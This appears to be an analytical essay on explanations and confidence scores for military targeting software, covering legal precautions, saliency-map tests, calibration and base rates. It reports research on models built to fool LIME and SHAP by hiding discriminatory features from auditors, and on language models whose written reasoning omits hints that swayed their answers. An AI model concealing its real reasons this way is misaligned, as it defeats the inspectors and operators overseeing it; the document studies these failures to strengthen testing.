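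An article in JUSTICE, a lawyers' association journal, defends the software by pointing to the same early position in the process. It says Israeli procedures confine AI to intelligence gathering, and people at later stages corroborate the findings and obtain a legal review. If the corroboration draws on sources that the software did not use, the commander has independent grounds for the decision, and the reasons for the flag matter much less. If the reviewers look again at the same intercepted calls, they may well repeat the software's mistake. The legal need for an explanation therefore depends on what evidence the later stages add, which a general description of the procedure does not establish.

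The legal argument is also limited. The treaty does not mention explanations, and if attackers need not own the best reconnaissance equipment, it is hard to see why they must buy explainable software. The duty to do everything feasible is therefore a much stronger argument for displaying facts a system already stores than for fully explaining how a neural network works.

### Once the doubt is on the screen

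Suppose software flags a house as a weapons store, gives it a score of 62 percent, and shows a report from last week that a family has moved in. If the strike is planned and can wait a day, the commander has an obvious reason to send a drone for another look. If the drone finds a family and no weapons, article 57 requires the commander to call off the attack. If it finds both, the commander must still weigh the expected harm to the family against the military advantage. A commander who approved the strike without a second look would also have trouble defending that decision, because a log could show that the warning was on the screen.

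Disclosed doubt does not forbid every strike. If somebody seems about to fire rockets at nearby troops from the same house, there may be no time for a second look, and under the British formula a reasonable commander might go ahead. Cases are harder when commanders are short of time because their own side chose a fast pace. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) rejects lack of time as an excuse when a party has deliberately compressed the time for verification. An ICRC (2019) blog article on urban warfare also accepts that the law may sometimes require a commander to slow down or stop until more information arrives. But the ICRC casebook acknowledges that lawyers still disagree about which precautions are "feasible", and that the urgency and importance of the target can affect the answer. Commanders may also lack the means to check. Voss expects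 many requests for new intelligence to go unanswered in a large war, and notes that commanders' collection priorities rarely include civilian objects. A display can then raise a doubt that nobody can resolve, and the presumption of civilian status has to decide the case.

Since doubt shown on the screen can later count against the commander, a cautious legal office might prefer a screen without scores. Ignorance offers some protection. The 1987 commentary accepts that those who order attacks cannot have personal knowledge of every target, and Quéguiner would hold the intelligence service responsible if it supplied unreliable information. But a commander who could have asked about the data and did not may still fail the "should have known" test. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that commanders should have known of the risk in the strike on the school in Minab, because analysts had reportedly flagged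 uncertainty about the building.

A system can also display too much doubt. No classifier is certain, so if every score below 100 percent counted as "slight doubt", every strike would need further reconnaissance and operators would soon click past the warnings. Schmitt and Schauss observe that states have always attacked some targets despite some doubt. A useful display would have to separate ordinary uncertainty from doubt that requires further reconnaissance, and the law sets no numerical threshold for making that distinction.

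People may also misread the uncertainty they are shown. According to Voss, the word "likely" in American intelligence reports can describe an event with a probability of only 55 percent, which may surprise some commanders. Voss also describes a habit among analysts of turning uncertain evidence into a plain yes or no. If commanders do the same, they will treat a score of 62 percent as a yes, and the number will make the decision look careful.

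### Training in place of reasons

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) doubts that explanations help the people who use military AI much. He thinks they are valuable to engineers, who need to find out why a system failed, but that soldiers mainly need to know when a system will and won't work. Soldiers have fired missiles that home in on radar emissions for decades, and they can use them responsibly without understanding each choice a missile makes if its behaviour is predictable.

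Wood also expects explanations to work badly in combat. An explanation short enough to read will omit some of the subtle factors behind the output, while a complete one will be too long and technical. Worse, armed forces may treat explanations as a substitute for expertise. They might let barely trained people operate the systems, move operators freely between systems, or mark the software as "explainable" on a checklist and stop checking who is competent to use it.

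Wood proposes the military dog and its handler as a model for opaque systems. Nobody can read a dog's mind, yet armed forces train assault dogs until they are predictable, and a good handler knows the situations in which a particular dog may misbehave. Wood can distinguish at least six kinds of sniffing in a pet dog, Buddy. A written guide would not help a stranger much, because being told that Buddy sniffs "faster" when Buddy knows there is food to be found means little to someone who doesn't know the dog's usual pace. An animal psychologist could explain dogs in general and still predict Buddy less well than Wood can. A later article, *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026), develops the comparison, partly because the model leaves responsibility with the human handler. Wood admits that the comparison is imperfect and offers it as a starting point.

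This view is compatible with the law, which lets commanders rely on radar or an experienced scout's judgement without a full account of how either works. A track record is also evidence of how uncertain a system's recommendations are. If a system has been right 97 times in 100 under conditions like today's, that figure may help a commander more than a list of reasons would. Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces cannot comply with the law if they field a system without sufficiently understanding its behaviour. Wood could accept that, since extensive testing is a way to understand behaviour.

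Accuracy provides a further argument. Sullivan reports a common belief among AI researchers that the more accurate models tend to be the less explainable ones. Suppose that an opaque system is wrong in 4 of every 100 recommendations and an explainable one in 8. Let $e$ be the share of wrong recommendations and $d$, as before, error detection. The number of mistakes that get past the operators is then

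$$100\,e\,(1-d).$$

If operators catch 20 percent of the opaque system's errors, 3.2 errors per 100 recommendations get through. They would have to catch more than 60 percent of the explainable system's errors to let fewer through. If the explainable system were wrong in only 5 of every 100 recommendations, catching more than 36 percent would be enough. A legal requirement to explain could therefore increase or reduce civilian deaths, depending on the accuracy gap and how much explanations raise error detection.

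### The unusual case

A track record is an average, so it may not show how reliable the software is for the building a commander has to decide about. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 recommendations, the software is right 950 times, but it is right about only 6 of the 20 buildings that recently changed from military to civilian use. A commander who knows only the overall figure would assume the software is 95 percent likely to be right about a converted barracks, when its accuracy for such buildings is 30 percent.

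More testing would help, but rare cases seldom appear in tests. Even if the software had been right about all 20 buildings, its true error rate on such buildings could be as high as about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Enemies also try to create unfamiliar cases. Quéguiner recalls the decoys that Yugoslav forces set up during the NATO bombing of 1999. Wood concedes that training can never cover every situation and that such systems will still be able to surprise their handlers.

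Wood's answer is that good handlers recognise when a situation is likely to cause trouble. That is reasonable, but a dog's handler usually stands in the same street and can see the crowd or smell the food, while an operator at a headquarters may see only a box on a map. To recognise the barracks as a risky case, the operator has to know that it changed hands, which the box does not show. In the example of Buddy, Wood writes that the owner's responsibilities depend on why the dog is sniffing, so the reason matters there too, though Wood knows it from long familiarity instead of from a display.

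Familiarity may also be harder to acquire with software. A dog handler often learns quickly whether the dog was right, whereas an operator who approves a distant strike may never find out who was in the house. A developer can also replace a model overnight, which leaves the operators' experience out of date. Wood's argument further assumes that armed forces act in good faith and set their systems to avoid false positives, even if that means missing some real targets. If a force lowers the threshold to get a longer list of targets, the system's earlier track record no longer applies.

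Wood's 2026 article describes a narrower limit. A system may reliably find enemy vehicles and guide weapons to them without taking account of nearby civilians. A commander could then learn a good deal about distinction from its reliability, but nothing about whether the strike would cause excessive harm.

These arguments do not show that an explanation would have caught the error about the barracks. A heatmap over the gate might only have made the error more convincing, and Wood cites a classifier whose heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" were nearly the same. Misleading reasons can be worse than none, because a careful commander knows that a bare flag still needs checking but may take plausible reasons as a sign that the checking is done. A commander who trusted the display in good faith might well have acted reasonably, so civilians would die without a clear breach by the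 person who ordered the strike. Responsibility might then fall on those who chose the display, if they knew or should have known that it misled people. This gives armed forces a legal reason to test explanations before relying on them, as they would test any other source of intelligence.

### What tests and experiments can settle

Much of the dispute is about facts that engineers can measure, such as whether the displayed reasons reflect what the model did, whether the scores match the error rates (including in rare kinds of cases), and how much less accurate an explainable model is. If the accuracy gap turns out to be small for the kinds of data that targeting software uses, the argument that explanations lead to more deaths becomes much weaker.

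Wood and Sullivan also make competing predictions about people, and one experiment could test both. Researchers would need operators with long experience of one system and others with brief training, and would show the reasons to half of each group. Everyone would review the same mix of right and wrong recommendations, including some unusual ones. If Wood is right, experience should improve error detection far more than reasons do, and reasons may even harm the briefly trained group. If Sullivan is right, experienced operators without reasons should still miss errors that the reasons would have exposed. The researchers would also have to count the right recommendations each group rejected. A further group could see only facts about the data, such as its age and any conflicting reports. This would give Wood's handler something like a dog handler's view of the street.

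An experiment could also show whether commanders who see a doubt look further or simply approve. It could not determine how much doubt the law allows, or whether a shortage of time excuses a commander whose own side created it. Those questions depend on what states accept as reasonable, which practice can influence. Woodcock and Dorsey worry that fast, AI-supported targeting will gradually change what counts as a reasonable mistake. If researchers found that nine in ten commanders approve a strike at 62 percent, one lawyer might take that as evidence of a training failure and another as evidence of what a reasonable commander does.

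## Technical tests of whether explanations reflect the model

Software generates the reasons on an operator's screen, and it can be wrong about the model it describes. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the model's output, while plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to a person. The heatmap over the whaling ship's harpoon was plausible because a harpoon looks somewhat like a gun, but its plausibility does not establish that the classifier relied on the harpoon.

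If a model flags a lorry as a missile launcher because of the dirt track under it, a faithful heatmap would mark the track and give the operator a reason to object. A heatmap that marked the lorry would hide that reason. An unfaithful display can therefore lower error detection however carefully operators read it. A faithful display can help operators catch errors, but not all of them, because a model can also be wrong for reasons that look sensible.

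### How software produces an explanation

The simplest saliency map measures how strongly the score reacts to a tiny change in each pixel. If $x$ is the image and $S(x)$ the score for a label, the map is the gradient

$$E(x)=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x},$$

and the software colours the pixels with the largest values. A popular variant, Grad-CAM, does a similar calculation on one of the network's last layers and yields coarse patches instead of single pixels. Other methods need no access to the inside of the model. RISE, which HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB used for the whaling ship, covers random parts of the picture and records how the score changes.

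Gradients can miss an important feature when the model is already very sure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the score $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$. Raising the feature from 0 to 1 lifts the score from 0 to 0.993, but the gradient at 1 is only 0.034 because the curve is almost flat there. The usual fix, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along the path from a baseline (here 0) to the actual input and recovers the full 0.993.

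LIME, a method for any kind of model, makes many altered copies $x'$ of a case, feeds them to the model $f$, and fits a much simpler model $g$ to the results:

$$\min_{g}\;\sum_{x'}\big[f(x')-g(x')\big]^2\,\pi_x(x')+\Omega(g).$$

The weight $\pi_x(x')$ makes copies close to the original count for more, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. The operator then reads the weights of $g$, which approximates $f$ only near this case.

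Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In a hypothetical example, software gives a person a score from 0 to 100 based on three features: calls with a known member of an armed group, frequent changes of phone number, and regular visits to a certain house.

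| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Calls | 30 |
| Phone changes | 10 |
| House visits | 20 |
| Calls and phone changes | 50 |
| Calls and house visits | 70 |
| Phone changes and house visits | 20 |
| All three | 90 |

Let $v(S)$ be the score when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and $N$ the set of all features. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

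In words, the software adds the features one at a time in every possible order, notes how much the score rises when feature $i$ joins, and averages the rises. Phone changes add nothing when they come first, 20 after calls alone, nothing after house visits alone, and 20 when they come last. The weights are $\tfrac13,\tfrac16,\tfrac16,\tfrac13$, so

$$\phi_{\text{phone}}=\tfrac13(0)+\tfrac16(20)+\tfrac16(0)+\tfrac13(20)=10.$$

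The same sum gives 45 for calls and 25 for house visits. Together they make 80, exactly the distance from 10 to 90.

These figures depend on whom the software compares the suspect with. The table uses somebody with none of the three features. If the software instead uses a neighbour who also goes to the house every day, house visits no longer set the suspect apart. Their contribution drops to 0, that of calls rises to 60, and that of phone changes stays at 10, although the model, the suspect and the score of 90 haven't changed. Sarpong and Commey don't regard this as a defect, since the two comparisons answer different questions, but they insist that anyone who shows such numbers say which comparison they used. An operator who saw "house visits: 0" might never ask who else uses the house.

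Software can also retrieve examples instead of dividing up a score. It may show stored images that resemble the new one, or rank the training images by an estimate of how much each influenced the result. Only the ranking is meant to describe how the model reached its output, because a search tool can rate two images as similar even if the classifier did not treat them alike.

### Heatmaps from models that have learned nothing

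*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether heatmaps reflect what a network has learned. The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned was left. A heatmap that reflects that learning should then change completely. The second test shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised them, which left it no better than chance on new images. Its heatmaps should look different from those of a properly trained network.

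Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed when the model's weights became random. The crisp pictures from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM hardly changed. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The numbers in the map changed, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph, because the method multiplies the gradient by the image. An edge detector, which outlines shapes without any trained model, gave strikingly similar pictures. A sharp outline of a tank could therefore show an operator what was in the input image without showing how the model assessed it.

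*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that this result depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed too when the pictures were specially built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the tests to software that draws boxes around objects, which is closer to what targeting systems do. Sarpong and Commey now ask for at least one such check with any published heatmap and treat a pass as necessary but not sufficient.

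Beyond that, a map's faithfulness is harder to measure. A common approach is to delete the pixels that the map marks as important and check whether the score falls. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found such measures statistically unreliable and inconsistent, so ranking methods by them may mean little. The methods also disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods use different baselines, but it is more of a problem for an officer who sees a single map and doesn't know what it measures.

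### Cues that nobody was looking for

The most important case for catching mistakes is a model that relies on an irrelevant cue that nobody suspects. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately built such models in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They stamped a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of one age group, so a network meant to estimate bone age learned to look for the tag. In other versions, the cue was a striped pattern or a blurred background.

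Four heatmap methods found the tag reasonably well when the testers knew about it and chose tagged images. On the bone-age task, the maps' similarity to an ideal map was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. None of the methods reliably exposed the blur. When the testers had only ordinary images without the cue, the heatmaps gave no conclusive sign that anything was wrong. Ranking the training images also helped only if the tester already knew which image to try. In a user study with 200 people, participants who had not been warned about the cue did not conclusively reject the defective models with any type of explanation.

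The maps also marked the tag for non-defective networks that ignored it. These maps had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 with the map that would have been correct for a defective network. A bright patch over what seems to be a gun barrel is therefore weak evidence that the model used the barrel.

The negative result may be slightly overstated. By the study's own rule of thumb, three of the four methods gave only weakly similar maps for the sound and defective networks on ordinary bone-age images, so the defect did leave traces. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues through such comparisons. A developer with both networks could use this, but an operator has only one network and no sound version to compare it with.

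Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) report a very similar result for military radar images in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*. They examined eight networks trained on MSTAR, a 1990s set of radar images of ten target classes that researchers still use as a benchmark. They divided each image into the target, its radar shadow and the surrounding ground, and computed Shapley values for these regions, much as in the three-feature case above. Although the ground contains no information about what kind of vehicle is on it, it accounted for 27 to 50 percent of the attribution in networks that classified 93 to 98 percent of the test images correctly. The most accurate network relied on the ground the most.

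The networks could rely on the background and still score well because the ground around each class had its own brightness and texture, and the test images came from similar scenes. The exact percentages depend on what the researchers put in place of a missing region, and MSTAR is small. But a test record of 98 percent, the kind of evidence Wood would give an operator instead of reasons, would not have revealed the problem, and that score might not hold on different terrain. The Shapley values revealed the problem to engineers who already suspected the background.

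An operator would find radar heatmaps harder to judge than these engineers did. *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024) notes that shadows and interference spots also influence radar recognition networks, so a heatmap that highlights areas outside the vehicle is not necessarily wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) tested heatmaps against a known answer by planting false radar reflections that deceived three classifiers, then checking whether the heatmaps marked them. Maps of 10 pixels found between 23.5 and 73.6 percent of the planted points, and maps of 50 pixels found between 54.9 and 90.7 percent, though larger maps probably also mark more unaltered pixels.

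### Explanations that a developer could fake

All of these tests assume an honest developer. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, dropped that assumption. Both methods question the model with altered copies of a case, and many of those copies are unlike anything in real data, so software can learn to recognise them. The researchers built a classifier

$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real case}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

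in which $f$ decided only by race or gender and $\psi$ by a harmless feature. On data about criminal defendants, local crime and credit, LIME ranked the harmless feature first almost every time and SHAP did so in most cases. On real cases the classifier went on discriminating.

A supplier could use the same method to hide that a system for scoring people relies on their ethnicity or neighbourhood. The problem can also arise without deception, because explanations rest partly on how a model behaves on impossible cases, and even an honest model's behaviour there is more or less arbitrary. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence, and Sarpong and Commey recommend restricting the altered copies to realistic ones. They also summarise attacks by outsiders, in which tiny changes to an image redraw the heatmap but barely change the prediction. Those changes were digital, and making them with paint on a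 real vehicle would be much harder. The obvious protection against a dishonest supplier is to give inspectors the model itself, since a hidden switch between $f$ and $\psi$ is much easier to find from the inside.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining opaque models is the wrong project. An explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong some of the time. If explanations agreed with the model 90 percent of the time, a system making a hundred recommendations a day would give a wrong account of the model for ten of them, and the screen would not show which ten. An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs using different features from the ones the model uses. Rudin gives the example of journalists who approximated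 COMPAS, a proprietary American tool for predicting reoffending, with a formula that included race. They concluded that COMPAS used race, though it may not have.

Rudin would instead use models simple enough to read. COMPAS uses more than 130 items of information about a defendant, but a three-rule model based only on age and past crimes predicts reoffending equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data, and being able to read the model helped Rudin's team find mistakes in the data. Rudin claims more generally that opaque models usually have no significant advantage for structured data with meaningful features.

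If readable models could score people on proxy features about as accurately as black boxes, an explainability rule would carry little risk of causing deaths through lost accuracy. A commander could also see how many points each feature adds and notice which features are missing. Many judges may not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which a readable model would have made obvious. But Rudin's evidence comes from courts, hospitals, power grids and banks, not from armed forces. A readable model's inputs may also be opaque. For example, "calls with a known member" could depend on a voice-recognition model that nobody can interpret.

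Images are harder, as Rudin concedes. The best-known attempt is the prototype network. According to *xAI-CV* (2025), it learns a set of typical image patches for each class, measures how closely regions of a new picture resemble them, and adds up the similarities to choose a label. The operator sees the region next to the stored patch. *This Looks Better than That* (2024) defends the approach by arguing that a person can audit each comparison and the simple sum that follows.

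There are two objections to this. *This actually looks like that* (2024) observes that the crop on the screen does not match the area the network used, so even here the display is not faithful, and proposes a network that fixes this. *Birds look like cars* (2025) shows a more basic problem. A prototype network sorted birds into species with 85 percent accuracy by comparing them with patches from pictures of cars. Its comparisons were part of the calculation but made no sense to a person. An officer who saw a warship's bow matched to a bus would know not to trust the explanation, but would learn nothing about the ship from it.

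### Reasons written by language models

A language model can give its reasons in ordinary sentences, which are much easier to read than a heatmap. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's white paper already outlines a chat assistant that helps an operator identify an eligible target. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, researchers call the text a chain of thought. The model generates this text in the same way as any other, so it does not necessarily describe how the model reached its answer.

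In the standard test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint towards one option, and select the cases in which the answer changes. The hint very probably caused the change, so faithful reasoning should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the early studies. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that suggested answers and similar cues changed models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning. In 2025, an Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint that had influenced its answer 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so an officer should not take detail as a sign that an explanation is faithful.

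Those figures no longer describe models in general. Young gave the same kinds of hint to 12 newer and older open-weight models in 41,832 runs, and the rate at which they acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. A good rate for one model therefore doesn't show that another will do well. Measurements of the rate are also rough. In earlier work, Young graded the same answers in three ways and got rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

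Young found that when a hint tempted models to agree with the user, they failed to mention it nearly half the time. If an officer types that a vehicle looks like a launcher, the reply may argue for a launcher from the imagery without mentioning the officer's suggestion, and the officer would then mistake the reply for a second opinion. By a keyword count, the models acknowledged hints about 87.5 percent of the time in their working notes but only about 28.6 percent of the time in their final answers, so a targeting display that showed only the final answer would omit most of the disclosures.

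Other tests interfere with the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists the usual ones, such as demanding an answer before any reasoning, inserting errors, or replacing the text with filler. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed single steps from the reasoning of 16 models that were at the frontier in March 2026. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18 percent of the steps were necessary. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which was specially trained to reason, 74 to 88 percent were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24 percent on medical questions.

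Low figures are partly a result of easy tasks, since a model that can answer immediately does not need its written reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) argues that how much the reasoning matters depends partly on the difficulty of the task. This is mildly encouraging for hard targeting questions, but the reasons given for routine flags, which operators are likely to approve with little scrutiny, could have little effect on the model's answers.

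*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) adds that written reasons are complete only if they contain all the information in the input that bears on the answer. In the earlier example of the clinic in the office building, if a report of the clinic lowered the model's estimate, written reasons that omit it are incomplete, even if every sentence in them is true.

A model's stated reasons can be faithful without being good. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (November 2026) found no consistent association between the faithfulness of a model's reasoning and whether its answer was right. Less faithful reasoning did tend to accompany more uncertain answers (correlations from 0.33 to 0.80), so a developer might use low faithfulness as a warning that an answer is uncertain.

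### Signals from inside the model

Some researchers examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on its own account. Young mentions work that used probes, small tools trained on that activity, to test whether it contains information about an answer's correctness that the written reasoning lacks. If it does, a system could warn an operator that an answer may be wrong even when its written reasons look fine.

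An older technique, concept activation, measures how far a prediction depends on a concept that a person defines with examples. In Adebayo and Muelly's experiments, it detected the tag and the stripes when testers checked for them, missed the blur, and was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps. But it can only test concepts that people think to define, so a developer would have to think of grass before checking whether "launcher" depends on it. Sarpong and Commey also point out that research on a network's internal circuits examines what the model computes, not which features mattered for one prediction. For now, that makes such research better suited to an inspector who must approve a model than to an officer with a flag to review.

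### What a rule could demand

Sarpong and Commey end with a ten-item checklist for researchers who publish feature attributions. It includes the exact score being explained, the reference it is compared with, the result of a randomisation check, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known ways the method fails. The checklist is a proposal, not a standard, but a defence ministry could require suppliers to provide the same information. Most of it would stay with the testers, since the operator needs only the reference, in plain words such as "compared with an average resident of this district".

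A ministry should also require a planted-cue test on the kind of data the system uses. Testers would train a copy of the model on images with a false cue, such as a particular fence beside every launcher, and colleagues who don't know the cue would check whether the display reveals it. They would repeat this with a copy trained without the cue to count false alarms. For a language model, they would plant suggestions and irrelevant documents and count how often the on-screen text discloses their influence. If a display revealed the cue in all of 59 independent trials, the testers could say with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than 5 percent of such cues. The supplier should not run the test, because Slack and colleagues showed that a supplier could easily prepare for it.

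Where a system scores people on listed features, the supplier should have to build a readable model as well and justify using the opaque one by a measured difference in accuracy. Any scoring system could also report how the score changes when each feature is left out in turn. In the invented case, suppose the threshold for a flag is 60. Without the phone changes the score is 70 and the flag stands, but without the house visits it is 50 and the flag disappears. These scores are direct outputs of the model, whereas the 45, 25 and 10 divide credit among the features, though the scores still depend on what is substituted for the missing feature. An operator who saw them would know to find out who was really visiting that house.

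If an explanation fails its tests, the system should withhold it and instead show the age and number of the sources and any conflicting reports. The tests would have to run again after every update, because a result for one model is weak evidence about its successor.

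## Technical tests of whether confidence scores are accurate

Anyone with a record of outcomes can check a confidence score by counting, which is much harder to do with an explanation. If a system gives a thousand recommendations a score of 90 percent, about nine hundred should be correct. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (December 2021) describes an experimental US Air Force program that had learned to recognise a single surface-to-surface missile from a slanting view. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. According to Major General Daniel Simpson, the program was right perhaps 25 percent of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90 percent. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. This is one general's remark about one experiment, without a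 published method, but it suggests how far a score can be from actual accuracy.

### Where the number comes from

An image classifier first computes a raw score $z_k$ for each label it has learned. A formula called softmax then turns the raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose the raw scores are 4 for "missile launcher", 2 for "lorry" and 0 for "bus". Softmax converts these to about 87 percent for the launcher, 12 percent for the lorry and under 2 percent for the bus. The screen shows 87 percent, and an operator will naturally take this to mean that 87 of every 100 flags like this one are launchers.

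A network that reports 90 percent confidence is not necessarily right 90 percent of the time. Softmax outputs look like probabilities, but *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that they need not match the real ones and that networks are often overconfident. Softmax also divides the full 100 percent among the labels the network has learned, so a network that knows only launchers, lorries and buses must split its score among those three even when the object is a combine harvester. Ratings of people also need checking. A rating from 1 to 100, like the one media reports attributed to Lavender, is only a ranking until someone checks how many of the people with a given rating belonged to the armed group in question.

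A score is calibrated if, for every value $p$,

$$P(\text{label is right}\mid \text{score}=p)=p.$$

To test this, researchers sort the predictions into bands by score and compare each band's average score with the share of its predictions that were right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in band $b$, $N$ is the total, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the share that were right and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is the mean score.

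Suppose 200 flags have a score of 90 percent and 150 of them are right. Accuracy in that band is 75 percent, 15 points below the score. If the whole test had 1,000 flags and the other 800 were perfectly calibrated, the expected calibration error would be $0.2\times15=3$ percent. A supplier could truthfully advertise that figure. Yet an operator who acts only on flags with a score of 90 percent would find one in four wrong, when a score of 90 percent should mean one in ten.

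For high-risk uses, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) suggests looking at the largest gap in any band, which here is 15 points. The formula also treats scores that are too high and too low alike, although for false positives the high ones are the danger. Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. If 30 percent of the vehicles in a test are launchers and the software gives every vehicle a 30 percent chance of being one, the scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help anybody pick out a launcher. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) therefore also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes, which improves when the software tells cases apart.

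### Two ways to repair a score

Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their time were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but worse calibrated, with calibration errors typically between 4 and 10 percent. They suggest that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, further training can still reduce its loss, the quantity that training minimises, by raising its confidence scores. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that other researchers confirmed some of these findings.

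Their remedy, temperature scaling, leaves the trained network unchanged but divides all its raw scores by a single number $T$ before applying softmax. Developers choose the $T$ that makes the known labels most probable on a set of images the network has not trained on. If $T$ is 2, the launcher's raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and its confidence score drops from 87 to 67 percent. On a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of one large network from 16.53 to 1.26 percent.

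Temperature scaling never changes the label, so it can't correct a wrong recommendation by itself. It can improve error detection only if operators check a flag scored at 67 percent more carefully than one scored at 87 percent, which has to be tested in experiments with people. When there are only two labels, temperature scaling also keeps the flags in the same order, so a wrong flag that scored above a right one will still score above it.

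Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, replaces the single label with a list of labels. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) describes the standard method. Developers again take $n$ images with known labels that the network has not trained on. For each image they compute $s=1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gave the true label, so a larger $s$ means a worse prediction. They choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, sort the values of $s$ from smallest to largest, and use the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the threshold $q$. For a new image, the software lists every label $k$ for which $1-p_k\le q$. The list contains the true label at least $1-\alpha$ of the time.

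With 99 images and an error rate of 10 percent, the threshold is the 90th smallest value. If that value is 0.85, the software lists every label with a probability of at least 15 percent. For the whaling ship in HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's white paper, the list would have included "training ship" at 28 percent and "patrol boat" at 20 percent. The officer would have seen a civilian label beside a military one, which is an easy way to present contrary evidence. But the list can contain only labels that the network has, and "whaling ship" was probably not one of them.

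The guarantee also holds only on average. Suppose that 95 of every 100 vehicles are lorries and 5 are launchers. If the lists contain the right label for 88 of the lorries and 2 of the launchers, they meet a 90 percent guarantee overall but are right for only 40 percent of launchers. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) adds that the lists are uninformative if the underlying score doesn't measure how unusual a case is.

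Conformal prediction makes one assumption, called exchangeability, that the images used to set the threshold and the new images are interchangeable, as if all were drawn at random from the same pool. Temperature scaling makes much the same assumption. In war, the assumption can fail even if every new image looks exactly like those used to set the threshold.

### The same detector with fewer targets

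The base rate is the share of real targets among everything a system examines. A detector might flag 90 percent of real targets and 5 percent of everything else. Its developers might test it on 10,000 cases, half of them targets, and an armed force might then use it in a district where 1 case in 100 is a target.

| | Test | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Cases examined | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Real targets | 5,000 | 100 |
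| Real targets flagged | 4,500 | 90 |
| Other cases flagged | 250 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are right | 94.7% | 15.4% |

The detector is no worse in the field than in the test. It simply examines far more people and objects that are not targets, and 5 percent of a large number is a lot of false positives. If $s$ is the share of targets it flags, $f$ the share of everything else it flags and $\pi$ the base rate, the chance that a flag is right is

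$$\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

If a supplier calibrated the flag on the test cases, the screen would show 95 percent confidence. That figure would be correct for the test cases, but in the field more than five of every six flags would be wrong.

Anyone who knows the base rate can easily make the correction. A flag multiplies the odds that something is a target by $0.90/0.05=18$. In the test, the odds were 1 to 1 before the flag and 18 to 1 after it. In the field, they are 1 to 99 before the flag and 18 to 99 after it. But an armed force seldom knows how many targets a district contains, since it uses the software to find out. If its best estimate of the base rate is between 1 in 50 and 1 in 200, the probability that a flag is correct is best stated as a range from 8 to 27 percent.

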